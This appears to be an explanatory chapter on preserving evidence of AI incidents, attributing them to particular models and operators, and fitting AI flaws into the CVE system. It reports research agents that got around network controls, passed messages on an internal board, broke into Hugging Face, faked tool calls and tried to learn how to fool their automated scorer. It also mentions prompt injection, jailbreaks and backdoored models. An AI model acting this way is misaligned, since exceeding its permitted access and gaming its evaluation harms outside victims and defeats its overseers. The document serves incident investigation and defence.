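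NIST (2026), in an abstract for its May workshop on AI incidents, lists "model drift baselines" among the records to set up in advance. For example, a deployer could run the same few hundred prompts every week and keep the answers, then use them to show that a model's behaviour changed between two dates.

A developer learns more from a successful reproduction than from a failed one. Success shows that the model can behave as the finder described, which is often enough to start work on a fix. It doesn't prove that the original event happened, because a forger could find a real flaw and then invent a victim.

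### Showing that a file has not changed

Many people can handle a piece of evidence before anyone examines it closely. Four methods help a later reader check that the file matches the one the finder collected.

A *hash* is a short fingerprint that software calculates from a file's contents. SHA-256, a common method, turns a file of any size into 64 characters. The hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba, while the hash of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. Nobody has published a practical way to make two different files with the same SHA-256 hash, so files with matching hashes are almost certainly identical.

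A finder can publish the hash of a log today and release the log next month. Anyone can then recalculate the hash to check whether the log has changed since the hash was published. Publishing the hash matters because a finder who kept both the log and the hash private could change the log and calculate a new hash.

A *trusted timestamp* adds a date from somebody else's clock. The internet standard RFC 3161 sets out the procedure:

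1. The finder calculates the file's hash and sends only the hash to a timestamping authority.
2. The authority adds the current time and signs the hash and time together with its private key.
3. The finder keeps the signed result with the file.
4. A later reader recalculates the hash, compares it with the signed one, and checks the signature using the authority's public key.

A timestamp from a timestamping authority proves that a file existed by the stated time, if the authority's clock was accurate and its signing key was secure. The file could be much older. The authority never sees the file's contents, so it can't vouch for them.

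An *append-only log* lets people add entries but not change old ones. One way to enforce this is to include each entry's hash in the next calculation:

```
hash 1 = SHA-256(entry 1)
hash 2 = SHA-256(hash 1 joined to entry 2)
hash 3 = SHA-256(hash 2 joined to entry 3)
```

If someone alters entry 1, hash 1 changes, and so does every hash after it. The log's operator could recalculate the whole chain to hide the alteration, so an outsider needs to keep a recent hash for comparison. *Halo-record* (Zorz, 2026) describes an open-source log of this type for AI agents. A vendor runs the log but cannot edit it, and the vendor's customers can verify it. A chain can't reveal an event that nobody logged.

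A *chain-of-custody record* lists everyone who handled the evidence, what they did and when. Here is an invented one for the mail server's log in the customer files case. A real record would name the people and give each hash in full.

| Time (UTC) | Person | Action | Hash begins |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 November, 09:12 | Deployer's engineer | Copied the log from the mail server to a read-only drive | 7f3a91c2 |
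| 10 November, 11:40 | Developer's investigator | Received a copy by encrypted transfer | 7f3a91c2 |
| 11 November, 08:05 | Developer's investigator | Made a second copy without customers' names | e05b44d8 |

The first two hashes match, so the file did not change on its way to the developer. The third differs because the investigator removed the names, a change noted in the record. Without that note, a reader who compared the files might suspect tampering.

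All four methods can show that a file existed by a given time and has not changed since, but not that its contents are true. If someone fakes a screenshot, hashes it, gets a trusted timestamp, enters the hash in an append-only log and documents every handover, the fake will pass every check. The methods are most useful when a machine applies them as an event happens, before anyone has a reason to alter the record.

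*Content credentials* have the same limit. They follow a standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group. A camera or program attaches to an image, video or other file a signed record of what made the file and how it was edited. Credentials from an AI image generator can help show that a picture came from that generator. But a camera can also sign a genuine photo of a fake chat on a screen. Many websites strip the credentials when a user uploads a file, so their absence proves nothing.

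### What developers should preserve

The fifth of the ten October practices from NIST, NSA and CISA is to "collect, retain, and analyze evidence". As Hoefer summarises the guidance, developers should preserve evidence, keep tamper-resistant logs and be able to reconstruct what their agents did. They should also find the root cause, write an after-action report, and strengthen their controls before restarting the system.

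Several of the technical practices affect what evidence will exist. The agencies ask developers to send any network traffic an agent needs through a monitored gateway, which can give investigators a record from outside the agent's environment. They also recommend single-use infrastructure where possible. If that means deleting a machine after each task, its logs will be lost unless the developer has copied them elsewhere.

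Developers should also keep the agent's exact instructions and the web pages and messages it read. Without these, an investigator can't tell a control incident from a prompt injection.

Darinor's *How to Build an Agent Audit Trail Before You Need It* (2026), a practitioner's blog post, points out that ordinary logs can work perfectly and still not show what the model saw, why it picked a tool or whose authority it acted under. The software that runs an agent assembles each prompt, so it can save what the model saw. The reason for a choice is harder to establish, and a model's written reasoning may not reflect what drove the choice. Japan's AI safety institute (Japan AISI) warns that when these reasons can't be observed, it is harder to judge how far an incident extends, and organisations may shut down more systems than they need to.

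The evidence also has to last until someone looks for it. According to Darinor, OpenAI's published default is to keep API data for 30 days. OpenAI took up to 55 days to discover its agent's break-in at the Medicare portal, and Hoefer reports that Anthropic did not detect July's false police tip until late September. A business that relied on a provider's 30-day copy could easily have lost the record before it knew anything was wrong.

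Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, calls the October document the government's most detailed cybersecurity guidance for AI test environments, but the guidance is voluntary. GovAI's September policy brief, *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, recommends that reporting rules specify which data developers must preserve. It notes that the investigations of OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face were voluntary and limited in scope, and left important questions open. NIST's November bulletin, *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), still lists evidence collection as an area for future work.

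On 3 December 2026, US Attorney General Todd Blanche issued a memo telling prosecutors to examine whether a company's records "permit a reliable account" of what people told an AI system to do and what it did, according to Robinson (2026), in *DOJ tells prosecutors to ask whether companies can reconstruct what their AI*. One suggested question is whether independent staff could reconstruct an agent's actions across several systems and outside companies. The memo creates no new legal duties and requires no particular method of record-keeping, but a company under investigation will be better placed if it can answer such questions.

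### Full logs and privacy

A complete log of the customer files case would contain the files themselves, so the company would repeat the leak if it published the log to prove what happened. Ordinary chat logs can also contain medical questions, trade secrets and details about people who never used the system.

Some businesses avoid this risk through *zero data retention*, under which the model's provider doesn't store prompts and answers after processing them, with some exceptions. This protects users if an attacker breaks into the provider's systems, but it removes a record that could settle a dispute. Robinson reports that prosecutors are to ask whether a company's choice of zero retention was reasonable given the risks, and whether it kept other evidence. It is still unclear how prosecutors will treat companies that limit retention to comply with privacy law.

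In May 2025, a US judge in The New York Times's copyright case against OpenAI ordered the company to keep output logs that it would otherwise have deleted, including logs of many chats that users had chosen to delete. OpenAI objected on privacy grounds. Its duty to keep new logs under the order ended that September.

A company can keep a full log without publishing it. It can store the log securely, publish its hash and let an independent examiner read the original. It can also reveal one entry without the others if it arranges the log as a *Merkle tree*. To build one, it hashes each entry, combines the hashes in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats until one hash remains, which it publishes. An outsider can then check that an entry belongs to a log of a million entries with only that entry, the published hash and about 20 other hashes. If the entries are short or predictable, the company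 should add random characters to each before hashing, or someone could guess the hidden entries and check the guesses against their hashes.

Turri proposes a de-identified channel so that engineers and whistleblowers can share details of failures without fear of reprisal. But those details may identify them, since a developer can use a request identifier to find the account that made the request. An independent body could receive the identifier in confidence, ask the developer for every record from that day, and then find the right one without revealing who reported the incident.

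## Establishing which model was responsible

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, announced that AI agents had broken into its systems. Its staff still did not know whose agents they were, even though they had a log of more than 17,000 of the intruders' actions, which is far better evidence than most people who discover an incident have.

*Attribution* means establishing which model, version and operator were responsible for an event. A headline such as "OpenAI's AI attacked Hugging Face" can contain four separate claims, although people often treat attribution as a single question.

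| Claim | Evidence that would support it | How it can mislead |
| --- | --- | --- |
| An AI system did it | Records of prompts, reasoning and tool calls, or failing that the pace and pattern of the actions | Ordinary scripts are fast too, and a person may be steering |
| This model did it | A record from whoever ran the model, showing which version produced each action | Models often misstate their own names |
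| This operator ran it | Account, payment and network records | An intruder may be using somebody else's account or machines |
| Someone intended it | The operator's instructions, and everything else the model read | An agent can do harm while pursuing a harmless instruction |

None of these claims establishes the next. OpenAI offers GPT-5.6 Sol to the public, for example, so a victim who somehow recognised the model would have a huge number of possible operators to consider. A victim who traced an intrusion to OpenAI's network would still not know which model was running there, or whether an outsider had taken over the machines.

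### What Hugging Face could establish alone

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributed the intrusion to an autonomous agent system working "end to end". The company inferred this from the pattern of activity, in which a swarm of short-lived machines carried out many thousands of actions. The inference was reasonable and turned out to be right, though a log of actions can't rule out that a person was directing the system.

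The company said it did not know which model was responsible. It suggested either a jailbroken commercial model or a downloadable model without restrictions. These were the obvious candidates, but the actual source was a developer that had been testing its own models with some safeguards switched off.

The disclosure also referred to an "attacker" and an "adversary", which suggests that someone intended the intrusion, though Hugging Face had no evidence about intent at that point. It still reported the intrusion to law enforcement, which was sensible because a company whose passwords have been stolen can't wait to learn the motive before acting.

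### Who told whom

OpenAI's technical report of 26 August gives the most complete chronology. It lists many events to the minute in UTC but gives only a date for the contacts between the two companies.

| Time (UTC where the hour appears) | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 11 July, 04:38 | Agents first obtain internal data from Hugging Face |
| 13 July | Hugging Face cuts off their access |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion and names no model or operator |
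| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the intrusion affected OpenAI's data |
| 19 July, 12:03 | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI to unusual activity on its own research systems |
| 19 July, 17:37 | OpenAI's responders begin stopping the test that the agents were taking |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and contacts Hugging Face, and the two compare evidence |
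| 21 July | OpenAI publicly names its models |

The alert on 19 July concerned later activity against OpenAI's own infrastructure, which according to the technical report played no part in the Hugging Face intrusion. Responders linked the alert to ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability, but had no sign of a connection to the break-in that Hugging Face had announced three days earlier. They came across the connection while cleaning up.

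Hugging Face detected the attack against it, and OpenAI detected something else that the same test had produced. A reader could easily conclude that OpenAI had noticed the attack, because OpenAI (2026) wrote in its statement of 21 July that its security team "discovered this anomalous activity internally".

Accounts of the companies' first contact give three different dates. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, summarises a talk that OpenAI staff gave on 5 August at Black Hat, a security conference, and lists the customer enquiry under 16 July. The technical report dates it to 17 July. Time zones could explain the difference, since a message sent on the evening of the 16th in San Francisco would have a UTC date of the 17th, but Willison may also have grouped two events under one heading. Security Affairs' *Reuters: OpenAI Agent Hacked Hugging Face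 for Days Before Being Detected* quotes Reuters as saying that the companies did not speak about the breach until around 20 July, which is true only of their conversation about OpenAI's responsibility.

### Why matching details worked

OpenAI read Hugging Face's account on 16 or 17 July and did not recognise its own agents in it. The account was accurate, and some OpenAI staff already knew that agents in the ExploitGym test were misbehaving. On 27 June an alert had led responders to agents using an internal software store as a message board. The on-call staff advised that the test could continue. On 5 July responders found that agents had gained administrator access to the store. OpenAI took the store offline and resumed testing on 7 July. OpenAI says its incident response leaders did not grasp the significance of the message board at the time.

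"AI agents broke into a company" could describe many events, so the resemblance didn't prompt anyone to connect the two. On 20 July the companies had three specific details to compare:

- OpenAI had found Hugging Face credentials in the agents' files, and Hugging Face had already replaced two of them because an intruder had taken them.
- The hostname (network name) of OpenAI's internal software store appeared in Hugging Face's investigation.
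- Both investigations had found the same account at a third company, which OpenAI calls "Organization 1" and which the agents had used to store files.

A rough calculation shows why such details carry so much more weight than a description. An investigator starts with the odds that two events are the same incident, then multiplies them by how much likelier each match is if they are the same than if they are unrelated. The figures here are invented:

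```
starting odds                              1 : 10,000
both involve AI agents       × 20      →   1 : 500
both involve one credential  × 100,000 →   200 : 1
```

The last multiplier would be much smaller if the credential had been public, because two unrelated intruders could both have found it. It could well have been public, since the agents had found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials in a public dataset and the credential for the Organization 1 account in a public archive of leaked text. If the two matching credentials were among the public ones, a multiplier of 100 might be fairer, and the odds would be only 1 to 5. OpenAI was suitably cautious, writing that the credentials made it "possible" that both companies were investigating the same incident and that the other two matches strengthened the connection.

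The hostname was probably the strongest evidence of the three, since a stranger would have had little reason to use the name of OpenAI's internal server. But the three matches only connected Hugging Face's intruder to OpenAI's systems, and they would also have appeared if an outsider had hacked OpenAI and attacked Hugging Face from there. To rule that out, OpenAI needed its own records of what its agents had done. The agents' transcripts also connected the actions to particular models.

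Hugging Face had extracted "indicators of compromise" (traces such as addresses and account names that help others recognise the same intruder) but published none in its disclosure. If it had included the hostname, OpenAI might have searched for it and found the connection on 16 July instead of 20 July. But publishing such details can also warn an intruder to change methods, so companies often share them privately. They can compare long random credentials safely by exchanging only their hashes.

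### Which models, and whether anyone meant it

OpenAI's first public answer named GPT-5.6 Sol and "an even more capable pre-release model". Many readers probably took the second model to be OpenAI's next product. A week later, on 28 July, the company added that it was an internal research prototype that it had never intended to release.

Estimates of each model's share came a month later from an outside review by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimated that about 95% of the agents in the attack ran on the research prototype and about 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol. It could not exclude a small contribution from other models.

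The agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, but without the filters that OpenAI uses to block hacking in the public version. The statement "GPT-5.6 did it" is therefore true, but it would mislead most customers, who would want to know whether the product they pay for was responsible. Attribution should cover the configuration as well as the model and version.

OpenAI says the attack was an unintended by-product of the models' attempts to pass the test. The instructions support this, since METR found that they limited each agent to exploiting one specified weakness in its assigned target. METR also found that agents joined the attack even though they acknowledged in their written reasoning that it was outside their task. Many of the tasks were also impossible, which pushed agents to look for ways to cheat. The test designers estimated that about 30% to 40% of the targets could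 not be exploited in the intended way.

Once the agents reached the message board, other agents gave them assignments, which METR thinks they may have treated as orders. But neither the operator nor a hostile outsider had directed the attack, so this was a control incident.

Accounts of the agents' aim also changed. In July OpenAI said the agents had broken in to get the test's solutions. METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could fool it. Either way, nobody at OpenAI appears to have wanted Hugging Face hacked, but that doesn't settle how much blame the company deserves for letting the test continue after 27 June.

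### An earlier start with each account

Press reports in July dated the start of the intrusion at Hugging Face to 11 July. Later accounts gave earlier start dates, each based on a different event.

| Published | Date given | What happened then |
| --- | --- | --- |
| July | 11 July | The intrusion at Hugging Face began |
| 5 August, OpenAI's talk | 8 May | An agent wrote a file to the internal software store |
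| 26 August, OpenAI's report | 20 April, 07:59 UTC | An agent wrote a file to the same store, the earliest write OpenAI had confirmed |
| 16 September, press | 13 May | Agents used two Hugging Face users' accounts to probe the site |

These files matter because agents later used the store to pass messages to one another. Coverage of the August talk gives two starting dates. Fortune's *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months* (2026) traces the origins to 7 May, when the training run began, while Willison's timeline dates the first file to 8 May.

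The technical report moved the date of the first file 18 days earlier, but a reader could easily miss this because the narrative still starts on 8 May and the April date appears only in the table of events on the last pages. CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* still gave the later month in its headline. OpenAI also limited its claim to confirmed activity in 2026 on that copy of the store, so an earlier file elsewhere would not contradict it.

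The September finding came from Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, a German researcher. *El hackeo a Hugging Face por los agentes rebeldes de OpenAI* (Erard, 2026) reports that agents took over two users' accounts on 13 May and sent files in unusual formats to Hugging Face's servers, apparently to look for weaknesses. OpenAI's report describes an agent using a publicly exposed user credential that day to search for a missing file, but it doesn't mention the files in unusual formats. It also gives 26 May at 20:04 UTC as the earliest confirmed time that an agent wrote a file to any outside platform. If Wiedermann-Moeller is right, agents had already done so 13 days earlier.

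CNA's *Exclusive-OpenAI's rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses* (2026) and Claims Journal's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Probed Hugging Face for Weaknesses* (2026) carried the same finding because both are copies of one Reuters story, which Erard also relied on.

Whether events in May belong to the same incident is also debatable. OpenAI says its agents used Hugging Face accounts on 26 May in an unrelated research project, and that it has no evidence connecting this to July's intrusion. *OpenAI agents hacked a software service before the Hugging Face incident* (Moon, 2026) reported another attack in May, on a service called RubyGems. An investigator could treat all of these as one long incident or as several with a common cause.

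How slow OpenAI looks depends on which event counts as the first warning sign. In July, Reuters reported that the model had first shown signs of troubling behaviour at least a week before OpenAI realised it was responsible. According to the technical report, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and getting forbidden internet access around 26 May, about 55 days before that realisation. A chronology should therefore give separate dates for the first warning sign, the first outside access and the first harm, and label each as the earliest known so far.

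### The outside review

OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to examine its agents' behaviour, and they agreed terms on 29 July. Two METR staff and one Redwood researcher spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. They took no payment but used roughly $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their 91-page report, though the reviewers could state whether anything important was missing.

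OpenAI also set the date window. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives it as 7 to 13 July, as does *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), a post by the Redwood reviewer. According to METR's report, the window formally opened on 26 June, but virtually all the transcripts dated from 7 July or later.

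That window left out every earlier date in the table above, as well as the attack on OpenAI's own systems, the alert on 19 July and the comparison of evidence on 20 July. The reviewers did not assess OpenAI's safeguards, its investigation, the extent of the damage or whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern. They did not see the technical report before publication or check its claims. Outsiders therefore have to rely on OpenAI's account for much of the chronology, apart from what Hugging Face can confirm from its own records.

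The review gives much stronger evidence about which models took part. The reviewers had about 1,300 transcripts, which OpenAI said were unredacted, and a copy of the message board with more than 70,000 messages and files. To test whether the set of transcripts was complete, they picked 100 messages at random and looked for the run that had produced each one. They concluded that the agents in their collection accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. If OpenAI had left out a large group of agents that used the board, this test would have exposed the gap.

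The records had other weaknesses. The transcripts gave approximate start and end times but no time for each action, so the reviewers reconstructed the action times and checked their method against 20 exact times from OpenAI. About 7% of the transcripts contained tool calls that agents had faked. These all appeared to be small experiments. OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, after agents had gained access that might have let them alter it. METR thought a significant alteration was unlikely but could not rule it out.

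The reviewers could not read so much text in six days, so they had GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation, analyse most of it. They acknowledged that they might not have noticed if its analysis had misled them. They could not query the research prototype because OpenAI had restricted access to it. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wants outside experts to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data in future.

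METR also disclosed a conflict of interest. Its staff knew that a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting reviewers. They say this influenced some drafting and redaction decisions, but they stand by their conclusions.

### Identifiers for agents

Hugging Face might have reached OpenAI a week sooner if the agents' traffic had carried a label. Alan Chan and colleagues proposed *agent identifiers* in *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024), as a way for outsiders to learn that they are dealing with an agent and, in some designs, who is responsible for it. One version could work like this:

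1. The operator publishes a public key and a contact address.
2. The operator's network gateway signs each request that an agent sends to a website, and adds a number for that run.
3. The website checks the signature against the public key and saves the run number.
4. If something goes wrong, the website sends the number to the operator, who looks up the model, its version and its instructions.

The signature would identify the operator without revealing publicly which customer or employee started the run. Part of this already exists. RFC 9421, an internet standard from 2024, describes how to sign web requests, and OpenAI's ChatGPT agent signs its requests this way.

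Identifiers would also help inside a company. Many of OpenAI's research runs shared one credential for the software store, so finding it in a log did not identify the run responsible. OpenAI removed the shared credential from new runs in early July. The agents had chosen names for themselves on the message board, but these did not identify them reliably. The reviewers first took "PHASEONE" for a project stage and learned only on their third visit that it referred to an agent. Two agents had used versions of the name.

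The main limitation is that a straying agent may not send its traffic through the route where the operator signs it. In July the agents got around OpenAI's network controls and sent some of their traffic through other companies' services, which would probably have dropped any signature. An operator can make this harder by blocking all unsigned traffic, but the block depends on the same controls that the agents got around. Criminals who run downloaded models on their own machines have no reason to sign anything.

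A valid signature can also be misleading. Someone who steals an operator's private key can make an attack look like the operator's work, much as an intruder on OpenAI's network could have done in July. Hugging Face could not have determined intent even from a genuine signature, because an attack that OpenAI had ordered would carry the same signature as one OpenAI knew nothing about.

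## Shared identifiers: what the CVE process does and where it fits AI

OpenAI and Hugging Face had to compare a hostname, stolen credentials and an account name before concluding they were investigating the same incident. Once someone has done this matching, a shared identifier saves others from repeating it. The CVE process has supplied such identifiers for software vulnerabilities since 1999. AI has no identifiers as widely accepted for either model flaws or incidents.

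### One vulnerability, from discovery to record

Suppose many businesses manage their AI agents with a program called Deskhand (an invented example), and its login page still accepts a user's old password after the user changes it. A researcher discovers this and asks for a CVE number.

The numbers come from CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs), which include software vendors, open-source projects, security researchers and national response teams. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), in force since 25 August, give the first chance to assign a number to the CNA with the most appropriate scope, which is usually the vendor.

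A vendor therefore often decides whether its own product has a vulnerability, but the rules limit how long it can stall. If the flaw is already public and the vendor refuses to assign a CVE number or doesn't answer within 72 hours, a supervising organisation called a Root decides whether a vulnerability exists. If one does, the Root must get another CNA to assign the number within 72 hours of learning of the refusal. When a vendor has no CNA, MITRE typically assigns the number as a last resort.

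Deskhand's vendor is a CNA and gives the flaw the number CVE-1900-4821, from a batch it has already reserved. (The programme keeps the year 1900 for examples.) While the number is *reserved*, the vendor and the researcher can use it in emails and draft announcements, but the public list gives no details, which is useful during an embargo.

Once the vendor announces the vulnerability, it should publish the CVE record within 24 hours and must do so within 72. The record might contain:

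```
Number:       CVE-1900-4821
State:        published
Product:      Deskhand 4.0 to 4.2 (fixed in 4.3)
Cause:        CWE-287, improper authentication
Description:  The login page accepts an old password after a change.
Reference:    the vendor's security advisory of 20 April
```

A CVE record must give at least one product that is or may be affected, the type or cause of the vulnerability, a description in English, and a public reference other than the record itself. The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) is a standard list of weakness types. Since August, a CNA that can't yet determine the cause may add it later. The rules don't require a severity score, a discovery date or any information about attacks.

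If the researcher goes public before the vendor is ready, people who look up the CVE number from a news story may find it still marked as reserved. *The Rundown* (jericho.blog, 2021) describes this gap between disclosure and when a record appears.

### Rejected and disputed records

If two of the vendor's teams each gave the flaw a number, the vendor would keep one and reject the other. The rejected number stays on the list so that people know not to use it. Most rejections happen before publication. According to runZero's *All American CVE Rejects*, CNAs had rejected 1,648 numbers from 2025, 1,545 of which never had a published record.

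The vendor might instead argue that Deskhand deliberately accepts old passwords for ten minutes so that users don't lock themselves out. The record can then stay published with a "disputed" tag and an explanation. Under the CVE Program's *CVE Record Dispute Policy*, a CNA of last resort may also publish a new record with this tag when the available evidence doesn't prove that a vulnerability exists.

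Minutes of the CVE Board (2025), which governs the programme, record a disagreement over how to handle disputes that never end. Some participants suggested that a group with several perspectives should make a final decision, while others preferred to show both sides and let readers decide. CNAs that can't reach a clear decision should err on the side of assigning a number, so a CVE number makes a claimed vulnerability easier to discuss but doesn't prove the claim.

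### What the dates in a record mean

Here is a possible history of the Deskhand flaw, with the date fields in its CVE record:

| Date | Event | Date field |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 January | Vendor reserves a batch of numbers | Reserved |
| 3 February | An intruder first logs in with an old password | None |
| 2 March | Researcher discovers the flaw | None |
| 4 March | Researcher tells the vendor | None |
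| 9 March | Vendor confirms the flaw and gives it a number | Assigned (optional) |
| 20 April | Vendor releases a fix and an advisory | Public (optional) |
| 21 April | Record appears on the CVE list | Published |
| 6 May | Vendor adds an older affected version | Updated |

The vendor had known about the flaw for less than seven weeks when it released a fix. Someone who took the reserved date for the date of discovery would think the vendor had known for 15 weeks. The CVE Program warns in its format documentation that the reserved date does not necessarily show when anyone discovered the vulnerability, told the vendor or made it public.

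The published date is similarly limited, since a vulnerability may have been public for years before anyone requested a number. The updated date changes whenever the CNA submits a new version of the record, whether to add an affected product or correct a typo. The year in the number can be the year the vulnerability was first disclosed, the year the record was published or the year the number was reserved.

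None of these dates is when attacks began. The vendor may not know that date, and in this example it would have to search old login records to find the 3 February intruder. CISA, the US civilian cybersecurity agency, keeps a separate catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers have exploited, but its dates are when CISA added each entry. The CVE format has an optional timeline where a vendor could give labelled discovery and exploitation dates.

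### Severity scores and the National Vulnerability Database

The US National Vulnerability Database (NVD), which NIST runs, copies published CVE records and adds information to some of them. This *enrichment* can include a severity score from 0 to 10 under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), a weakness type, and product names in a form that software can match against a company's inventory.

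The NVD slowed sharply in early 2024 and built up a large backlog. NVD's *Vulnerability Status* page, which NIST updated in April 2026, includes the status "Not Scheduled" for records that are outside the NVD's scope or too low a priority. A missing NVD score may therefore mean that nobody has assessed the vulnerability rather than that the risk is low. An existing score may also be out of date, because the NVD doesn't routinely review a record that changes after enrichment.

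Severity also differs from urgency. At a forum the CVE Program (2026) held in July, Ray Carney of the security company Tenable pointed out that an organisation can't tell from a CVE record what to fix first. A business that exposes Deskhand's login page to the open internet has more reason to hurry than one that allows access only from its own office, though both will find the same record.

### The April 2025 funding scare

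A letter from MITRE to the CVE Board, made public on 15 April 2025, warned that MITRE's government contract to run the programme would expire on 16 April. CISA extended the contract for 11 months at the last moment. If it had lapsed, old records would have stayed available, but vendors and researchers could have lost the central service for publishing new ones.

The scare strengthened the case for alternatives. Several CVE Board members announced a foundation that they hoped would take over the programme and reduce its dependence on one government. GCVE (2026) is a scheme in which separate organisations can issue numbers without a central authority, and its record format builds on CVE's. Decentralisation would protect against the loss of a single funder, but it also makes it easier for one vulnerability to get several numbers.

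The CVE programme has continued since the extension ran out in March 2026, with MITRE still its secretariat. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (2026) reports that CISA wants AI companies to be more closely involved. The CVE Program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* would let leading AI developers assign numbers to vulnerabilities that their models find in other companies' products. The developers would have to check for duplicates, and they could not assign a number where the vendor has its own CNA. For other vendors, they would have to wait 72 hours before assigning one. The pilot is due to run for an initial six months and end with a formal review. It covers vulnerabilities that AI models find, not flaws in the models themselves.

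### What one number buys

If the problem had no CVE number, Deskhand's vendor might call it a "password update issue", a security firm an "authentication bypass" and a newspaper "the Deskhand hole". A business could easily install the fix for one and think the other two were still unfixed. When all three accounts give the same CVE number, its staff can search once and see that a single update is enough.

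The number only helps if people agree on what counts as one vulnerability. CNAs mainly ask whether two problems are *independently fixable*. If Deskhand also lets users guess passwords without limit, the vendor can fix that separately, so it gets its own number. When a CNA isn't sure whether two problems can be fixed separately, it should assign one number. Products that contain the same faulty code share a number, but products with similar mistakes in different code get different ones.

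CNAs can correct these decisions later by merging or splitting numbers. When they merge two, they are supposed to consider which record came first and which number people already use, because changing the number would break the link to older news stories and advisories.

### Where CVE fits AI and where it does not

The software around a model can have ordinary bugs, such as the one in Deskhand's login page or a flaw that makes a program run an attacker's hidden code when it opens a model file. Both can receive CVE numbers, and CNAs may not refuse to assign one solely because a product uses AI. *S3C2 Summit 2025-07* (2026), a record of a government meeting on software supply chains, likewise argues that people can create CVEs for AI products because AI is software.

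Prompt injection is harder to fit into the CVE process. According to the CVE Board's minutes, a draft playbook from the programme's AI working group found that most problems arise in the applications that use models rather than in the models. An agent might read a malicious email and forward customer files to the sender. If the agent's email tool was supposed to ask the user before sending anything outside the company and didn't, the vendor can release a version that fixes the check. But there may be no such fix for the model's tendency to follow instructions in an email.

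The medical chatbot that confuses milligrams with micrograms in Portuguese fits even less well:

| Question | Deskhand's login page | Medical chatbot |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Which versions have the flaw? | 4.0 to 4.2 | Unclear, if the developer updates the model without changing its name |
| Where does the flaw end? | At one faulty check | It may extend to other units or languages |
| What is the fix? | Version 4.3 | Retraining or a filter, which may only make the error rarer |
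| Who else has it? | Products with the same code | Perhaps other developers' models, with no code in common |
| Can an attacker breach security with it? | Yes | No |

The last row alone excludes the chatbot's error, because conditions without a security impact should not count as CVE vulnerabilities. A jailbreak is more debatable, since somebody deliberately gets around a rule. But the CVE rules also exclude most ways of bypassing "inherently imperfect" detection, and many safety filters would fit that description.

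OpenAI is a CNA, and its assignment policy (OpenAI, 2025) has a similar scope. OpenAI generally assigns CVE numbers to security vulnerabilities in software it distributes, but not to those on its own servers. Jailbreaks, hallucinations and other model behaviour are out of scope and go through separate reporting channels.

It is reasonable to treat server faults differently because customers have nothing to install once OpenAI has repaired its server, but they may still need to know whether an intruder read their data before the repair. The CVE rules allow records for hosted services and recommend assigning a CVE number when a vulnerability could cause significant harm or when people other than the supplier need to act or assess their risk.

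### Whether AI flaws need their own numbers

Extending CVE would use a system that security teams already know. If agreement develops that an unfamiliar "vulnerability-like" issue matters, the programme must consider whether to update its rules. It is also adding specialist CNAs. TechInformed reports that the programme has authorised the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit whose AI arm works on agent security, as a CNA with a narrow initial scope.

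NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* argues against extending the CVE system to most models. NVIDIA, which makes AI chips and software, asks whether a flaw is specific to one model and whether a CVE number would help users fix it. It compares attacks on models to SQL injection, in which an attacker slips database commands into a web form. The database runs the commands as designed, and the mistake is in the application that passed them on. NVIDIA's one likely exception is a model that somebody deliberately trained to misbehave when its input contains a hidden trigger, because users can identify and remove the poisoned model file.

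This argument is persuasive for weaknesses that every model shares, because a hospital would learn nothing new from a number for "language models can be jailbroken". It is less persuasive for the Portuguese dosage error, which may affect only some models and which a hospital could avoid by switching products or checking every dose by hand.

A separate identifier could cover errors like this without stretching the definition of a security vulnerability. Longpre and colleagues note that AI flaws often affect several models or providers, and a new scheme could group them by behaviour rather than by shared code. The AI Vulnerability Database (AVID) already numbers AI flaws and has categories for both performance and security. But *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) counted only 40 public vulnerability entries in it, all from 2022 and 2023. Infosecurity Magazine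 reports 48,171 CVEs for 2025 alone. A hospital gains little from an AVID number if neither its supplier nor the press uses it.

There is also a case for not giving jailbreaks public identifiers. A tester can produce thousands of slightly different ones, and most will be obsolete after the next model update. The developer can keep them in a private test set and run it on each new version. A public entry might also help attackers if the developer has no fix.

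The best compromise is probably to assign identifiers only to AI flaws that someone outside the developer needs to act on, a test the CVE rules already contain. This would include the dosage error but not a jailbreak phrase that the developer blocks the same afternoon. The entry for the dosage error would also need different fields. Instead of "fixed in 4.3", it could link to a set of test questions and give dated results, such as 6 errors in 50 attempts in October and none in 1,000 in December.

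### Numbers for events

Suppose the same flaw causes a coding agent to delete one company's database on Monday and another company's on Friday. These are two incidents, with different victims, dates and losses. A single identifier would suit the engineer who has to repair the agent, but anyone using it to count losses would miss one of them. Several flaws can also contribute to one incident.

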